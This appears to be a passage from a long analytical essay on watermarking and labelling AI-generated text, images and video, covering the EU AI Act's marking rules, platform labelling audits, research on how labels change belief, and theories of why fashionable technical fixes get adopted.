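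| Marked texts found | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Share of texts with a mark | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 1% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 10% | 29% |

The third row uses the false positive rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated for a z above 4. Unlike software that looks for typical AI phrasing, a watermark detector lets the operator choose a very low false positive rate in advance, but it then misses more short texts. The last row uses the results of the 2026 MarkLLM test, in which most flags would have been wrong even if a tenth of the texts were marked.

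A correct flag means only that the text contains the watermark. If a school allows translation software, some of the 90 correctly flagged essays may come from students who broke no rule.

### Four aims

**Catching student cheating** is a realistic aim if teachers can use the detector. Aaronson told Axios that most academic cheaters make little effort, because otherwise they would do the work. A student who pastes in a 1,500-word essay from Claude the night before a deadline probably won't reword it thoroughly. One who does, or who uses a model without a watermark, will escape detection. Aaronson says Gemini's watermark has been of limited use to academics because Google tightly restricts use of its detector. A flag also can't show whether AI wrote the essay or only translated it, so a teacher would have to talk to the student and look at earlier drafts before deciding.

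**Tracing propaganda** with watermarks means facing a much more capable opponent. A government can run an open model on its own computers with the watermark switched off, or use one to reword Claude's output. Social media posts are also short, so each provides little evidence of a watermark. Investigators could partly solve this by combining posts from the same account. If each 40-token post has a green-list z of 1.9, a hundred of them together have a z of about 19. This might expose a careless operation, but it would reveal only which company's model helped, because the mark doesn't identify the user. A propagandist could also run a genuine leaked document through Claude and present the watermarked result as proof that the leak was fake.

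**Keeping AI text out of training data** suits a watermark better. Most people who publish AI text have no reason to hide it from a company that collects web pages, the texts can be long, and a false positive removes only one page from the collection. Suppose 100,000 of a million pages are by AI, and all of those are marked. A detector that catches 90 percent of marked pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would discard 90,000 AI pages and 9,000 pages by people, reducing the AI share from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. If half of the AI pages came from models that don't add a mark, the share would fall only to 5.8 percent, so the proportion of AI text that is marked matters as much as the detector's accuracy. Each company also has its own key, so anyone who wanted to filter out all marked text would need access to every company's detector.

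Current arrangements serve the aim of informing readers least directly, since readers can't run the test themselves. A newspaper or social media platform with access to the test could label text for them. Unlabeled text could still be AI-generated, though, and a label wouldn't show whether anyone had checked the facts. A press release that a human expert wrote and Claude translated would get the same label as one that Claude invented.

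## Marks and labels on AI-generated images and video

Images are easier to mark than text. Software can hide a pattern among an image's millions of pixels or attach a signed note to the file that says where the image came from. Companies have promised such marks since 2023, and the European Union now requires them. Regulators hope that marks will reduce several different risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception.

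### From voluntary promises to Article 50

In July 2023, seven American AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to develop systems to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated", according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). That October, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to study watermarks and other labels and write guidance on them, but the order didn't require private companies to mark anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

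California made marking compulsory with SB 942, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. Generators with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and their makers must offer a free detection tool. The law took effect on 2 August 2026, after a seven-month delay. China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it.

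Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is "technically feasible". So a provider whose mark disappears after heavy editing has not necessarily broken the law, because perhaps no available method would have survived. The duty doesn't cover routine editing help that leaves the content substantially unchanged. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, meaning realistic content that people could mistake for a genuine recording, to tell viewers that the content is artificial.

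The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure.

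The Code of Practice, published in June 2026, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* counts 82 signatories to the section on marking. Their main commitments are these:

- **Two marks:** images, audio and video carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark.
- **Free detection:** anyone who may come across the content can check it, though small providers may charge heavy users.
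- **Robustness:** the marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots and even a camera pointed at a screen, again as far as is technically feasible.
- **Shared access:** by 2 February 2027, people should be able to find the right detector without trying every company's in turn.
- **No removal:** signatories keep the metadata on files that users feed into their systems, and they don't sell tools for removing marks.
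- **A visible label:** organisations that publish deepfakes show an "AI" icon, or something equivalent, that viewers notice without clicking.

Signatories that run social networks or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. Unlike China's rules, Article 50 doesn't require a platform to look for marks on its users' posts or to display them.

### A pattern in the pixels and a note on the file

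The simplest pixel watermark works much like the green list for text. A secret key gives each pixel a plus or a minus. The software makes every plus pixel one brightness level lighter and every minus pixel one level darker, on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for anyone to see. The detector uses the same key to add up the plus pixels and subtract the minus pixels. In an unmarked picture the two sums nearly cancel, but in a marked one each pixel adds one extra level to the difference. The strength of the evidence is

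z = a√N / σ

where *a* is the size of the change, *N* is the number of pixels and σ is how much brightness typically varies across the picture. For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with σ at 50, z is 1,000 divided by 50, or 20, which is overwhelming evidence. If somebody crops the picture to a tenth of its area, z falls to 6.3, still very strong. A fragment of 100 by 100 pixels gives only 2, a score that about one in 44 unmarked pictures would reach by chance.

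This calculation assumes that the detector can match each pixel to its position in the original image. Cropping, resizing and rotating move the pixels, so practical systems such as Google's SynthID use neural networks trained to embed and find patterns that survive such edits.

The signed note, known to users as a Content Credential, follows the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began the work in 2021. When a generator creates a picture, its software records which tool made it, calculates a hash of the picture and signs both. If someone later crops the picture in compatible software, that software can add a second signed note that refers to the first. If someone alters the picture without updating the note, the hash no longer matches.

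NIST's phrase for blockchains, "tamper evident", describes this metadata better than The Washington Post's "tamperproof", but it applies only while the metadata is attached to the picture. Anyone can delete all of the metadata, and the picture then looks like the billions of files that never had any. A watermark is much harder to remove but usually contains less information. The Code requires both because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Many C2PA signatures use the 256-bit elliptic curves that came under suspicion in December 2026, so forged metadata could also become a problem.

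### One picture from generator to screenshot

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026), an association of public broadcasters, reports that OpenAI now embeds Google's SynthID watermark in its images and that its detector also looks for C2PA metadata.

| Stage | Signed note | Pixel watermark | What a viewer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator makes the file | Present | Present | Anyone with the file can check both marks |
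| Nora saves it | Depends on how she saves it | Present | The same, if the note survived |
| She posts it on a social network | Often removed | Should survive normal compression | A label, if the platform shows one |
| A follower takes a screenshot | Gone, because this is a new file | Should survive | Nothing, unless the label is in the shot |
| Someone photographs the screen | Gone | May be lost | Nothing |

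Users can remove credentials from a file by accident. In a quick test reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept their credentials when saved with the download button but lost them when saved with a right-click and "Save as". Watermarks are more durable, but they can fail too. The EBU found that Google's detector missed a Google-made image when given a photo of it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's detector failed on some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

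When a screenshot of an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge reaches a family chat group, it may still contain an intact watermark that nobody in the group can see. Someone would have to doubt the picture, guess which company's tool made it, and upload it to that company's detector. If they guess wrong, the detector will find no mark, and they could easily take that as evidence that the bridge really collapsed. The Code sets a February 2027 deadline for shared access, which is meant to solve this problem.

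### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Viewers are easiest to inform when a picture reaches a social network, because the platform can read the note automatically and show everyone a label. In October 2025, The Washington Post tested this with one Sora video on eight platforms. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit the same month and repeated it in March 2026 for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the generators' own detectors.

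| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | All eight removed the note, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 labelled correctly (33 percent) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
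| Indicator and WITNESS, August 2026 | Detectors from 13 companies | Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six recognised all its own company's images |

Much of this failure comes from poor coordination. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that in the March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Meta records AI origin in a different metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The results also varied with the device used to upload the file. Companies could fix such faults without new science. An Adobe director who helps lead the C2PA work told Indicator that many platforms read the notes and use them internally but don't show them to users.

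The auditors uploaded files from well-known generators and wanted the platforms to notice the marks. Someone trying to deceive people would presumably be better than Nora at avoiding a label. The percentages depend on which generators the auditors chose, so they don't measure what share of all AI content goes unlabelled. Every test took place before the grace period ended on 2 December 2026. All the platforms except Instagram improved between the two Indicator audits, while marking was still voluntary in the EU and California.

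### How labels change what people believe

The Code's drafters say that a label should tell people about a picture's artificial origin, not whether they can trust it. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that people considered information less accurate when it carried an AI label. The effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced content. An accurate flood warning with an AI-made map could therefore lose credibility because its publisher labeled the map.

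Labels can also affect the posts that don't have them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on an "implied truth effect", in which putting credibility warnings on only some items makes people find the rest more believable, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. Those warnings concerned disputed content, so the effect might be smaller for AI labels. But if a platform labels a third of its AI videos, viewers may treat the other two thirds as genuine. Labelling more of the videos would leave fewer unlabelled fakes, but it might also make each of those more convincing.

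The same review describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles that people had written. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

Many experiments are not designed to measure the full effect of labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points to an earlier study in which labels generally reduced belief in AI images. All the images in that study were AI-generated and misleading, so it couldn't show whether labels also reduce belief in harmless AI images or make people more trusting of misleading photographs taken with a real camera.

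A deepfake may still influence viewers who notice a label on it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 673 people in total, using a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. The video could still influence participants who had first read a warning that it was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a fake witness who accused somebody else of a crime. As the title indicates, giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective. Participants in an experiment have no stake in the accused person's reputation, so these results may not apply exactly to a politician whom viewers already know. But they are a reason to doubt that disclosure alone protects the person in the video.

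### A fabricated political video

A political operative who wants a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe can run an open model with the watermark switched off. Detectors then correctly find no watermark, and the platform has no metadata to read. Article 50(4) may require the operative to label the video, but someone trying to swing an election illegally is unlikely to comply. Under the Code, signatories are asked only to advise users of open-source systems against removing metadata.

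Unlabelled political fakes already spread widely. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes a TikTok video with what sounded like President Trump berating his Cabinet over the Epstein documents. The video had no AI label, and more than 3 million people viewed it within days, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. The Star doesn't name the generator, so we can't tell from this case whether a mark would have helped. Platforms largely relied on creators to label their own videos at the time, and the case shows the risk of doing so.

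Marks are more useful against a careless operative who uses a commercial generator. A newsroom could find the watermark in a few minutes and report which company's tool made the video, which is much stronger evidence than a reporter's opinion that the hands look odd. This works only if the tool adds a mark, and in October 2025 the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor C2PA metadata, according to The Washington Post. Article 50(2) now closes that gap for companies that serve the EU.

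### A fraudulent live call

In early 2024, criminals persuaded a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about US$25 million by using fake versions of senior colleagues in a video meeting. Marks are poorly suited to this threat, although the Code lists both fraud and impersonation as risks.

An employee on a live call has no file with a signed note to inspect. The fraudster can create the face and voice with software that doesn't add a watermark. Even if the stream did contain a watermark, the employee would have to check it while someone who looked like the boss was asking for an urgent payment. An automatic check by the meeting software would be more realistic, but it would still find only fakes that have a watermark.

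Nvidia is developing a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI in video instead of watermarks, and hopes to make it work on live streams. The EBU had mixed results with a demonstration version. A company can protect itself against impostors more cheaply by having staff call the person back on a known number and requiring a second employee to approve large transfers. These precautions work whether or not the impostor uses AI.

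### Sexual images and the nudification ban

Suppose a classmate uses an AI tool to turn an ordinary photo of a 19-year-old student into a realistic nude image, then sends it to the rest of the class with a large "AI" icon in the corner. Everyone understands from the label that AI made the image, but the student is still humiliated. Better detectors, sturdier watermarks and complete coverage by platforms would not change this, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real. A watermark might help the police find out which company's tool made the image, but only after the student has been harmed.

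The EU therefore treats this harm differently. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that sexualised images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok without people's consent caused outrage around the world in early 2026. The *Digital Omnibus* then added a ban on "nudifier" apps to the AI Act. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day the grace period for marking ended.

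The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by offering a system made to generate such material. A provider of a general image generator also breaks it if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards suggested in the law's preamble include filtered training data, models that refuse such requests, checks on the output, and a way to report misuse.

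| | Marking under Article 50(2) | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Make AI output detectable | Keep the system from producing the material |
| When it takes effect | After the image exists | Before the image exists |
| Does it depend on viewers? | Yes, someone has to check or see a label | No |
| Maximum fine for a large company | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover |

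Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who led the negotiations, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that these apps affect real people, "overwhelmingly women", and aim to humiliate and degrade them. The harm he described doesn't depend on deception, so the ban addresses it much better than a mark does, because the ban tries to prevent the image from being made.

The ban will not prevent every such image. The classmate could use an open model that someone has modified to remove its safeguards. The ban also covers people who use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act generally excludes private, non-professional use, so criminal law is more likely to apply to the classmate. The ban is only days old, and nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will enforce it. It may mainly affect apps that advertise openly and large services such as Grok, but that would still make such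 images harder for an ordinary teenager to produce.

### The case for marking

Most people who make AI pictures post them because they're funny or pretty, not as part of a disinformation campaign, and have no reason to remove a mark they may not know about. A generator that marks everything by default can therefore cover a large amount of content with almost no effort from users. Indicator says that platforms and AI companies have already applied billions of labels. Marking is useful to a viewer who wants to know whether a photo of a waterfall is real, even if professional forgers evade it.

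Marks can also stop innocent mistakes from spreading. Nora's picture of the bridge might begin as a joke among friends and reach strangers who take it seriously. She has no reason to remove the note, so the main obstacle is the platform, which would have to read it and label the picture before anyone calls the fire brigade. The Washington Post cites two researchers, Bandara and Gamage, who found that labels do inform people that content is fake.

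Labels can also benefit honest publishers. A newspaper can disclose an AI illustration in a form that readers recognise from other sites, and an artist can show which changes AI made to a photograph. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. A company that labels its advertisements voluntarily could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a good argument for a legal duty, which applies to both, provided that authorities enforce it.

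### Signing genuine footage instead

A different approach is to mark real images and video. The C2PA standard allows a camera with its own private key to sign each photo or video when it is taken. Sony and Nikon are members of the coalition behind it, and California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer such a feature from 2028. If a photojournalist films a minister taking a bribe, the signed file lets an editor check that the footage came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since.

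A major advantage of this method against the political operative with an open model is that it doesn't need the forger's cooperation. The people it helps want to prove something, so they have good reason to keep their signatures intact. It could also help when a politician dismisses genuine footage as AI-generated.

The signature doesn't guarantee that an image or video shows a real event. If someone displays a fake video on a good screen and films it with a signing camera, the camera will correctly sign the recording. This is another form of the input problem. Depth sensors or several shots from different angles could make the trick harder. Cameras can also have flaws. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image it hadn't taken.

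A bigger difficulty is that most existing cameras and phones don't sign anything, and they will remain in use for years. If viewers began to distrust all unsigned footage, they would dismiss a bystander's genuine video of a police beating because it came from an old phone. Bandara described this to The Washington Post as a potential dystopia in which people must mistrust every photograph "until it can be positively authenticated as being real". Some witnesses would also have good reasons not to attach details about their device to a video that might anger their government.

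Signed footage therefore works best where both sides already expect evidence of origin, such as between a photographer and a news agency. For the general public, it depends on the same platforms as AI labels do. In The Washington Post's test, all eight platforms removed the credentials that marked the Sora video as fake. A platform that strips metadata this way would also remove a camera's proof that a video was real.

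## Why a fashionable tool gets chosen

Experts had pointed out several of these gaps before anyone chose the tool. Before West Virginia first used its voting app, for example, NIST was asking agencies how they would detect false data when it was entered. So ignorance can explain only part of what happened. Scholars of organisations, politics and management have proposed other explanations, and they disagree about how foolish such choices are.

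### Solutions that wait for problems

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations with unclear goals, members who don't fully understand how the place works, and decision makers who come and go, with universities as the main example. A meeting or a budget deadline there is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. The decision depends heavily on which problems and solutions happen to be present together.

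Cohen and colleagues argue that a solution is somebody's product and may exist before the problem does. They call a computer "an answer actively looking for a question". Suppose a city's digital office must commit its remaining budget by 30 June. In May, residents complain about lost planning files, a deputy mayor returns from a blockchain conference, and a vendor offers a cheap pilot. The office may well put its planning files on a blockchain, though it might have hired two clerks instead if the conference had been in July.

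Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten decisions and twenty problems, and ran it in 324 variations. The decision makers always had enough energy, in principle, to solve every problem. On average, the simulated organisation made nine of the ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 percent of decisions solved any problems. The rest were made before any problem was attached to them, or after their problems had moved to another decision.

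These figures describe a model, and Talking About Organizations' *Inspired by Episode 39* calls the paper "far from an empirical study". The simulation also leaves out the idea that matters most here, that people with a particular solution look for a problem to apply it to. It represents all solutions by a single number for how effective effort is. Minutes and drafts from real organisations would be better evidence. They would count against the theory if they showed that staff usually described the problem first, compared several tools, and would have chosen the same one in another month. Cohen and colleagues expected the theory to cover only part of what any organisation does.

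The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the model to government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He describes "a community of specialists" whose ideas drift and combine in a "policy primeval soup", in a passage reproduced in University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. Ideas tend to survive if the specialists find them feasible, affordable and compatible with their values. Meanwhile, problems gain and lose public attention, and governments change. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and someone who has promoted a proposal for years attaches it to a problem that is getting attention. Windows close quickly, so a finished proposal has an advantage over a better one that needs another year of work.

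The West Virginia case fits this pattern only partly, because the soldiers' trouble with the mail was real and came before the offer of an app. The EU's nudification ban fits better. Lawmakers were already amending the AI Act when Grok's images caused outrage, and they added the ban to the amendment. The ban suited the harm well, so a policy window doesn't always lead to a poor match between measure and problem.

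Kingdon's account is hard to refute, since anyone can find a policy window after a law has passed. A fairer test would be to list proposals and likely windows in advance, then check whether the finished proposals passed more often when a window opened.

### Management fashions

Many organisations choose the same tool in the same few years, which chance meetings of problems and solutions don't explain. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, defines a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief" that a technique is at the forefront of progress. Shareholders and the public expect managers to be rational and to keep improving, but often can't tell which methods work. Managers can meet that expectation by adopting whatever others currently regard as advanced.

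Consultants, management gurus, business schools and the business press compete to supply fashionable management techniques. They sense what worries managers, select or invent a technique, then build and publicise a case for it. To be persuasive, the case has to make some shortcoming look urgent and the technique look like the best remedy. Abrahamson and Piazza (2020), in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age*, add that social media have radically changed how people find and spread new practices.

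Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve their product. The number of articles about quality circles rose sharply in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and had returned to its earlier level by 1986. Abrahamson cites an estimate that 90 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987.

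A technique can rise and fall in popularity without being a fashion. Abrahamson notes that a regulator might require it and later withdraw the requirement, or that it might solve a problem that then disappears. The theory also makes testable predictions, for example that new fashions tend to appear once less reputable organisations have copied the old one, because the leaders then want to look different again. Evidence that the leaders kept a technique everyone had copied, or that techniques spread just as fast without promoters, would count against the theory.

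### The technological fix and its critics

Officials may also believe that technology is the quickest way to deal with a social problem. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defended this belief in a 1966 essay, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* He argued that changing how millions of people behave is slow and uncertain, while a new device may require only a few decisions. Persuading a dry region to use less water is hard, for example, but engineers can build desalination plants. Weinberg accepted that these technological fixes often leave the underlying cause in place and can create new problems, but thought they could give slower reforms time to work.

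Evgeny Morozov attacked this way of thinking as "solutionism" in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). One of his examples is BinCam, a rubbish bin that photographs what people throw away and shares the pictures online to encourage recycling. Morozov objects that the designers of such devices assume they know the problem instead of investigating it. They reduce the difficult question of why people waste things to what a camera can record, and may never ask whether shame is a good reason to recycle.

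Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, raise a similar concern about watermarks, which they say people still treat as "silver-bullet solutions" to the challenges of synthetic content. Whether AI made a picture looks like a narrow technical question, and asking it lets people avoid harder ones about what platforms should remove and which institutions deserve trust.

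Certificate Transparency is a counterexample to the broadest version of Morozov's attack. It made false certificates much harder to use unnoticed, even though it didn't depend on making certificate authorities more honest or careful. Weinberg's defence is weaker for watermarks and age checks, because they still depend on the behaviour that a technological fix is supposed to make irrelevant. A desalination plant supplies water even if nobody uses less of it, but a watermark helps only if somebody checks it and acts on the result, and an age check fails if a child's older sister approves it.

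### What a label can be worth

The stock market offers unusually good data on fashions because share prices react within days. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied US companies that added ".com" or another internet term to their names. The name changes took place between June 1998 and July 1999, according to Financial Mail (2026). Such studies isolate the effect of an announcement by measuring abnormal returns, the part of a price change that general market movements don't explain.

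Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019), in *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, asked a similar question about blockchain. They searched the reports that US companies file on major events and found 736, from 224 companies, that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency. Their final sample was 82 listed companies with enough data (*Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They called a company "Existing" if its first report showed a real commitment to the technology or a track record in it, and "Speculative" if the report described something such as a vague future plan.

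A related study by Autore, Clarke and Jiang, summarised by CXO Advisory, looked at 207 stocks of companies that announced blockchain investments. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 US companies outside the technology industry said about AI on investor calls with the number of AI specialists they employed.

| What the companies did | Early abnormal return | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
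| Added ".com" or similar, 1998–1999 | 74% over ten days | No early reversal, but the gains ended with the dotcom crash |
| Announced a speculative blockchain plan | Positive over seven days | Mostly reversed within 30 days |
| Announced a blockchain investment, 2008–2018 | 15% | A 10% reversal over the next month |
| Talked about AI, 2016–2024 | Positive around the call | Weaker over 180 trading days if no AI hiring matched the talk |

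Companies that added ".com" to their names saw their share prices rise by about the same amount whether they had a little or a lot to do with the internet. Rau's *Name Changes* reports that after the crash, shares in companies that removed ".com" from their names gained about 64 percent over sixty days. Rau and two colleagues also found that investment funds that renamed themselves after a popular style attracted 30 percent more money over the next year but performed no better.

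Investors may still have considered more than the label. *What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) found that prices rose significantly more when a company changed its strategy along with its name. The studies may be compatible, since a company could already do some business online without announcing anything new. The blockchain evidence is clearer. Speculative companies made up 77 percent of the companies that issued blockchain reports during the boom, and investors responded more strongly when Bitcoin was rising. Investors barely reacted to reports from Existing companies, though Cheng and colleagues suggest that they may already have known about those projects.

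Fortune's *Companies’ Stocks Are Skyrocketing When They Pivot to Blockchain* (2018) describes experienced traders who weren't fooled by the blockchain label but bought shares in these companies because they expected others to do the same. A label can therefore raise a share price even when many buyers doubt the technology. All of this evidence concerns share prices, so it can explain why a company would want to be associated with blockchain, but not why a ministry would choose a blockchain.

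### Who gains from the choice

Vendors and their investors have the most obvious motive. If a word in an announcement can raise a share price by 15 percent, managers who own shares can profit from using it if they sell before the price falls back. Li found that companies whose managers' pay depended more on the share price were more likely to start talking more about AI without hiring to match. An unlisted start-up has a similar incentive when it raises money or looks for its first well-known customer.

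Officials need something concrete to announce, especially after a scandal. A promise that every AI image will carry a mark from August has a date and fits in a headline. Training forty fraud investigators may do more good, but the results could take years to appear and would be harder to credit to one minister. A fashionable choice is also easier to defend if it fails, because the official can point to other governments that made it.

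A cheap duty suits companies facing new rules better than a costly one. Nemecek and colleagues, who ran the small test of rewritten text, give four reasons why AI companies would favour weak watermarks.

- **Reputation:** a company gets credit for announcing a watermark even if nobody outside can test it.
- **Cost and risk:** a public detector helps people remove or forge the mark, while a restricted one requires secure systems for keys and access.
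- **Competition:** users who dislike the mark can move to a rival that doesn't add one.
- **Uncertainty:** governments may change the rules, as the United States did when Trump revoked Biden's order.

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) adds that the company that pays for the watermark may not benefit from it. A newspaper or a school may gain most from detecting AI text, but neither pays the AI company to watermark it.

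Suppose an AI company has revenue of €500 million. A strong, testable mark costs it €5 million a year and loses it another €10 million, 2 percent of revenue, to a rival without one. A weak mark costs €1 million a year and loses no customers. The company saves €14 million by choosing the weak mark, and it can put out much the same press release either way. If the law makes every rival use an equally strong mark, customers have no reason to leave, and the saving falls to €4 million. With a maximum fine of €15 million, the weak mark is still cheaper on average unless the chance of that fine is above about 27 percent.

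That chance depends on whether an authority can tell a strong mark from a weak one. Nemecek and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for robustness. The EU has since reduced the uncertainty about what companies must do. In July 2026 the European Commission judged that its Code of Practice adequately covers the marking duties, and its guidelines call the Code the only recognised practical framework of its kind across the EU, according to Delbianco and colleagues. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by 2 August. Signing is a fairly predictable way to show compliance, but it reveals little about how well a given mark works.

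*Watermarks Without Verification* tested the open version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection in computer code was close to chance. Because the law requires only what is technically feasible, a company that watermarks all the code its model writes might still comply, even if detection is that unreliable.

The reaction to Claude's watermark supports the argument about competition. The same paper cites press reports of users who cancelled their subscriptions, and says that a tool advertised as removing the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Neither the cancellations nor the endorsements show how much money Anthropic lost, and the company has since extended the mark to older models. Legal duties can evidently get companies to adopt marks that some customers dislike,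 whereas voluntary promises had mostly failed to do so for text.

Researchers respond to incentives too. A cryptographer who wants to study proofs may find more money for "proofs for AI safety" than for proofs in general, and can write the application honestly. The danger is more in which questions get studied than in false results, because a grant for watermarks won't pay for a study of whether fraud victims would have looked at one. Abrahamson cites research on an earlier fashion, corporate culture, in which academic writers seemed to adopt the language of the popular business press rather than the other way round.

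### From "cannot be altered" to "can be trusted"

These incentives also affect how people describe a tool. A guarantee usually has conditions attached, and each person who repeats it has a reason to drop one. A claim about a ledger might change like this:

1. An engineer writes, "If someone changes a stored entry, anyone who kept an independent copy can detect it."
2. The company's website says, "Records cannot be altered."
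3. An official tells reporters, "The records are secure."
4. A reader concludes, "The records can be trusted."

The website leaves out the people who must keep copies of the ledger and compare them. The official's version no longer says which attack the ledger protects against. The reader then takes an unaltered record as proof of the event it describes, and believes that the ore came from a clean mine or that the soldier voted for Baker. This can happen without anyone lying. Most buyers want ore that didn't finance a militia and don't value tamper evidence for its own sake, so a salesperson naturally talks about the ore.

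An exact technical claim also lends credibility to a vague claim made alongside it. A cryptographer who checks the technical claim will confirm it, and the public may take this as an endorsement of everything that follows. This happens especially easily with zero-knowledge proofs, because "the proof is correct" is true and sounds like a statement about the world, even when the proof concerns only a credential on a phone or a model's test score.

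Officials can't present a full security proof at a press conference, so they have to shorten the claim. They could say, "Later changes will show, but we still have to check what people enter," which is short enough for a headline and keeps the most important condition. It would also remind them to fund the checking.

### What fashions pay for

Fashions also produce tools that outlast them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, but the proofs had few large-scale uses for about three decades. Cryptocurrencies then created demand for them. Zcash, launched in 2016, uses them to hide who pays whom, and services built on Ethereum use related proofs so that one short check can replace repeating thousands of transactions. Investors paid for faster methods and software, much of which other people can reuse.

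No single user had paid for this before because it would have cost more than it was worth to any one of them. Suppose a good proof system costs $20 million to develop and would be worth $1 million to each of fifty hospitals, banks and regulators. Together they would gain $30 million, but any one of them would lose $19 million by paying for it alone. They could share the cost if they found one another and agreed on a design. A fashion can bring in the money without that agreement, because investors hope to profit from something else.

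This defence has limits. Researchers might have developed similar tools anyway, perhaps more slowly, and Google wanted such proofs for identity wallets. Investors also lost money on projects that produced nothing useful, and a fair account would include those losses. Even so, someone who wants to verify an AI model today benefits from work that earlier customers paid for, even if they thought they were buying something else.

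Fashions can also get rivals to agree on a standard. A watermark or a signed note is much more useful if everyone can read it, but no company gains much by going first. A company has more reason to join when governments, journalists and competitors are all discussing the same tool. The Code's many signatories suggest that this can work. Excitement about a tool doesn't guarantee agreement, however, and TradeLens failed to get enough of the shipping industry to collaborate.

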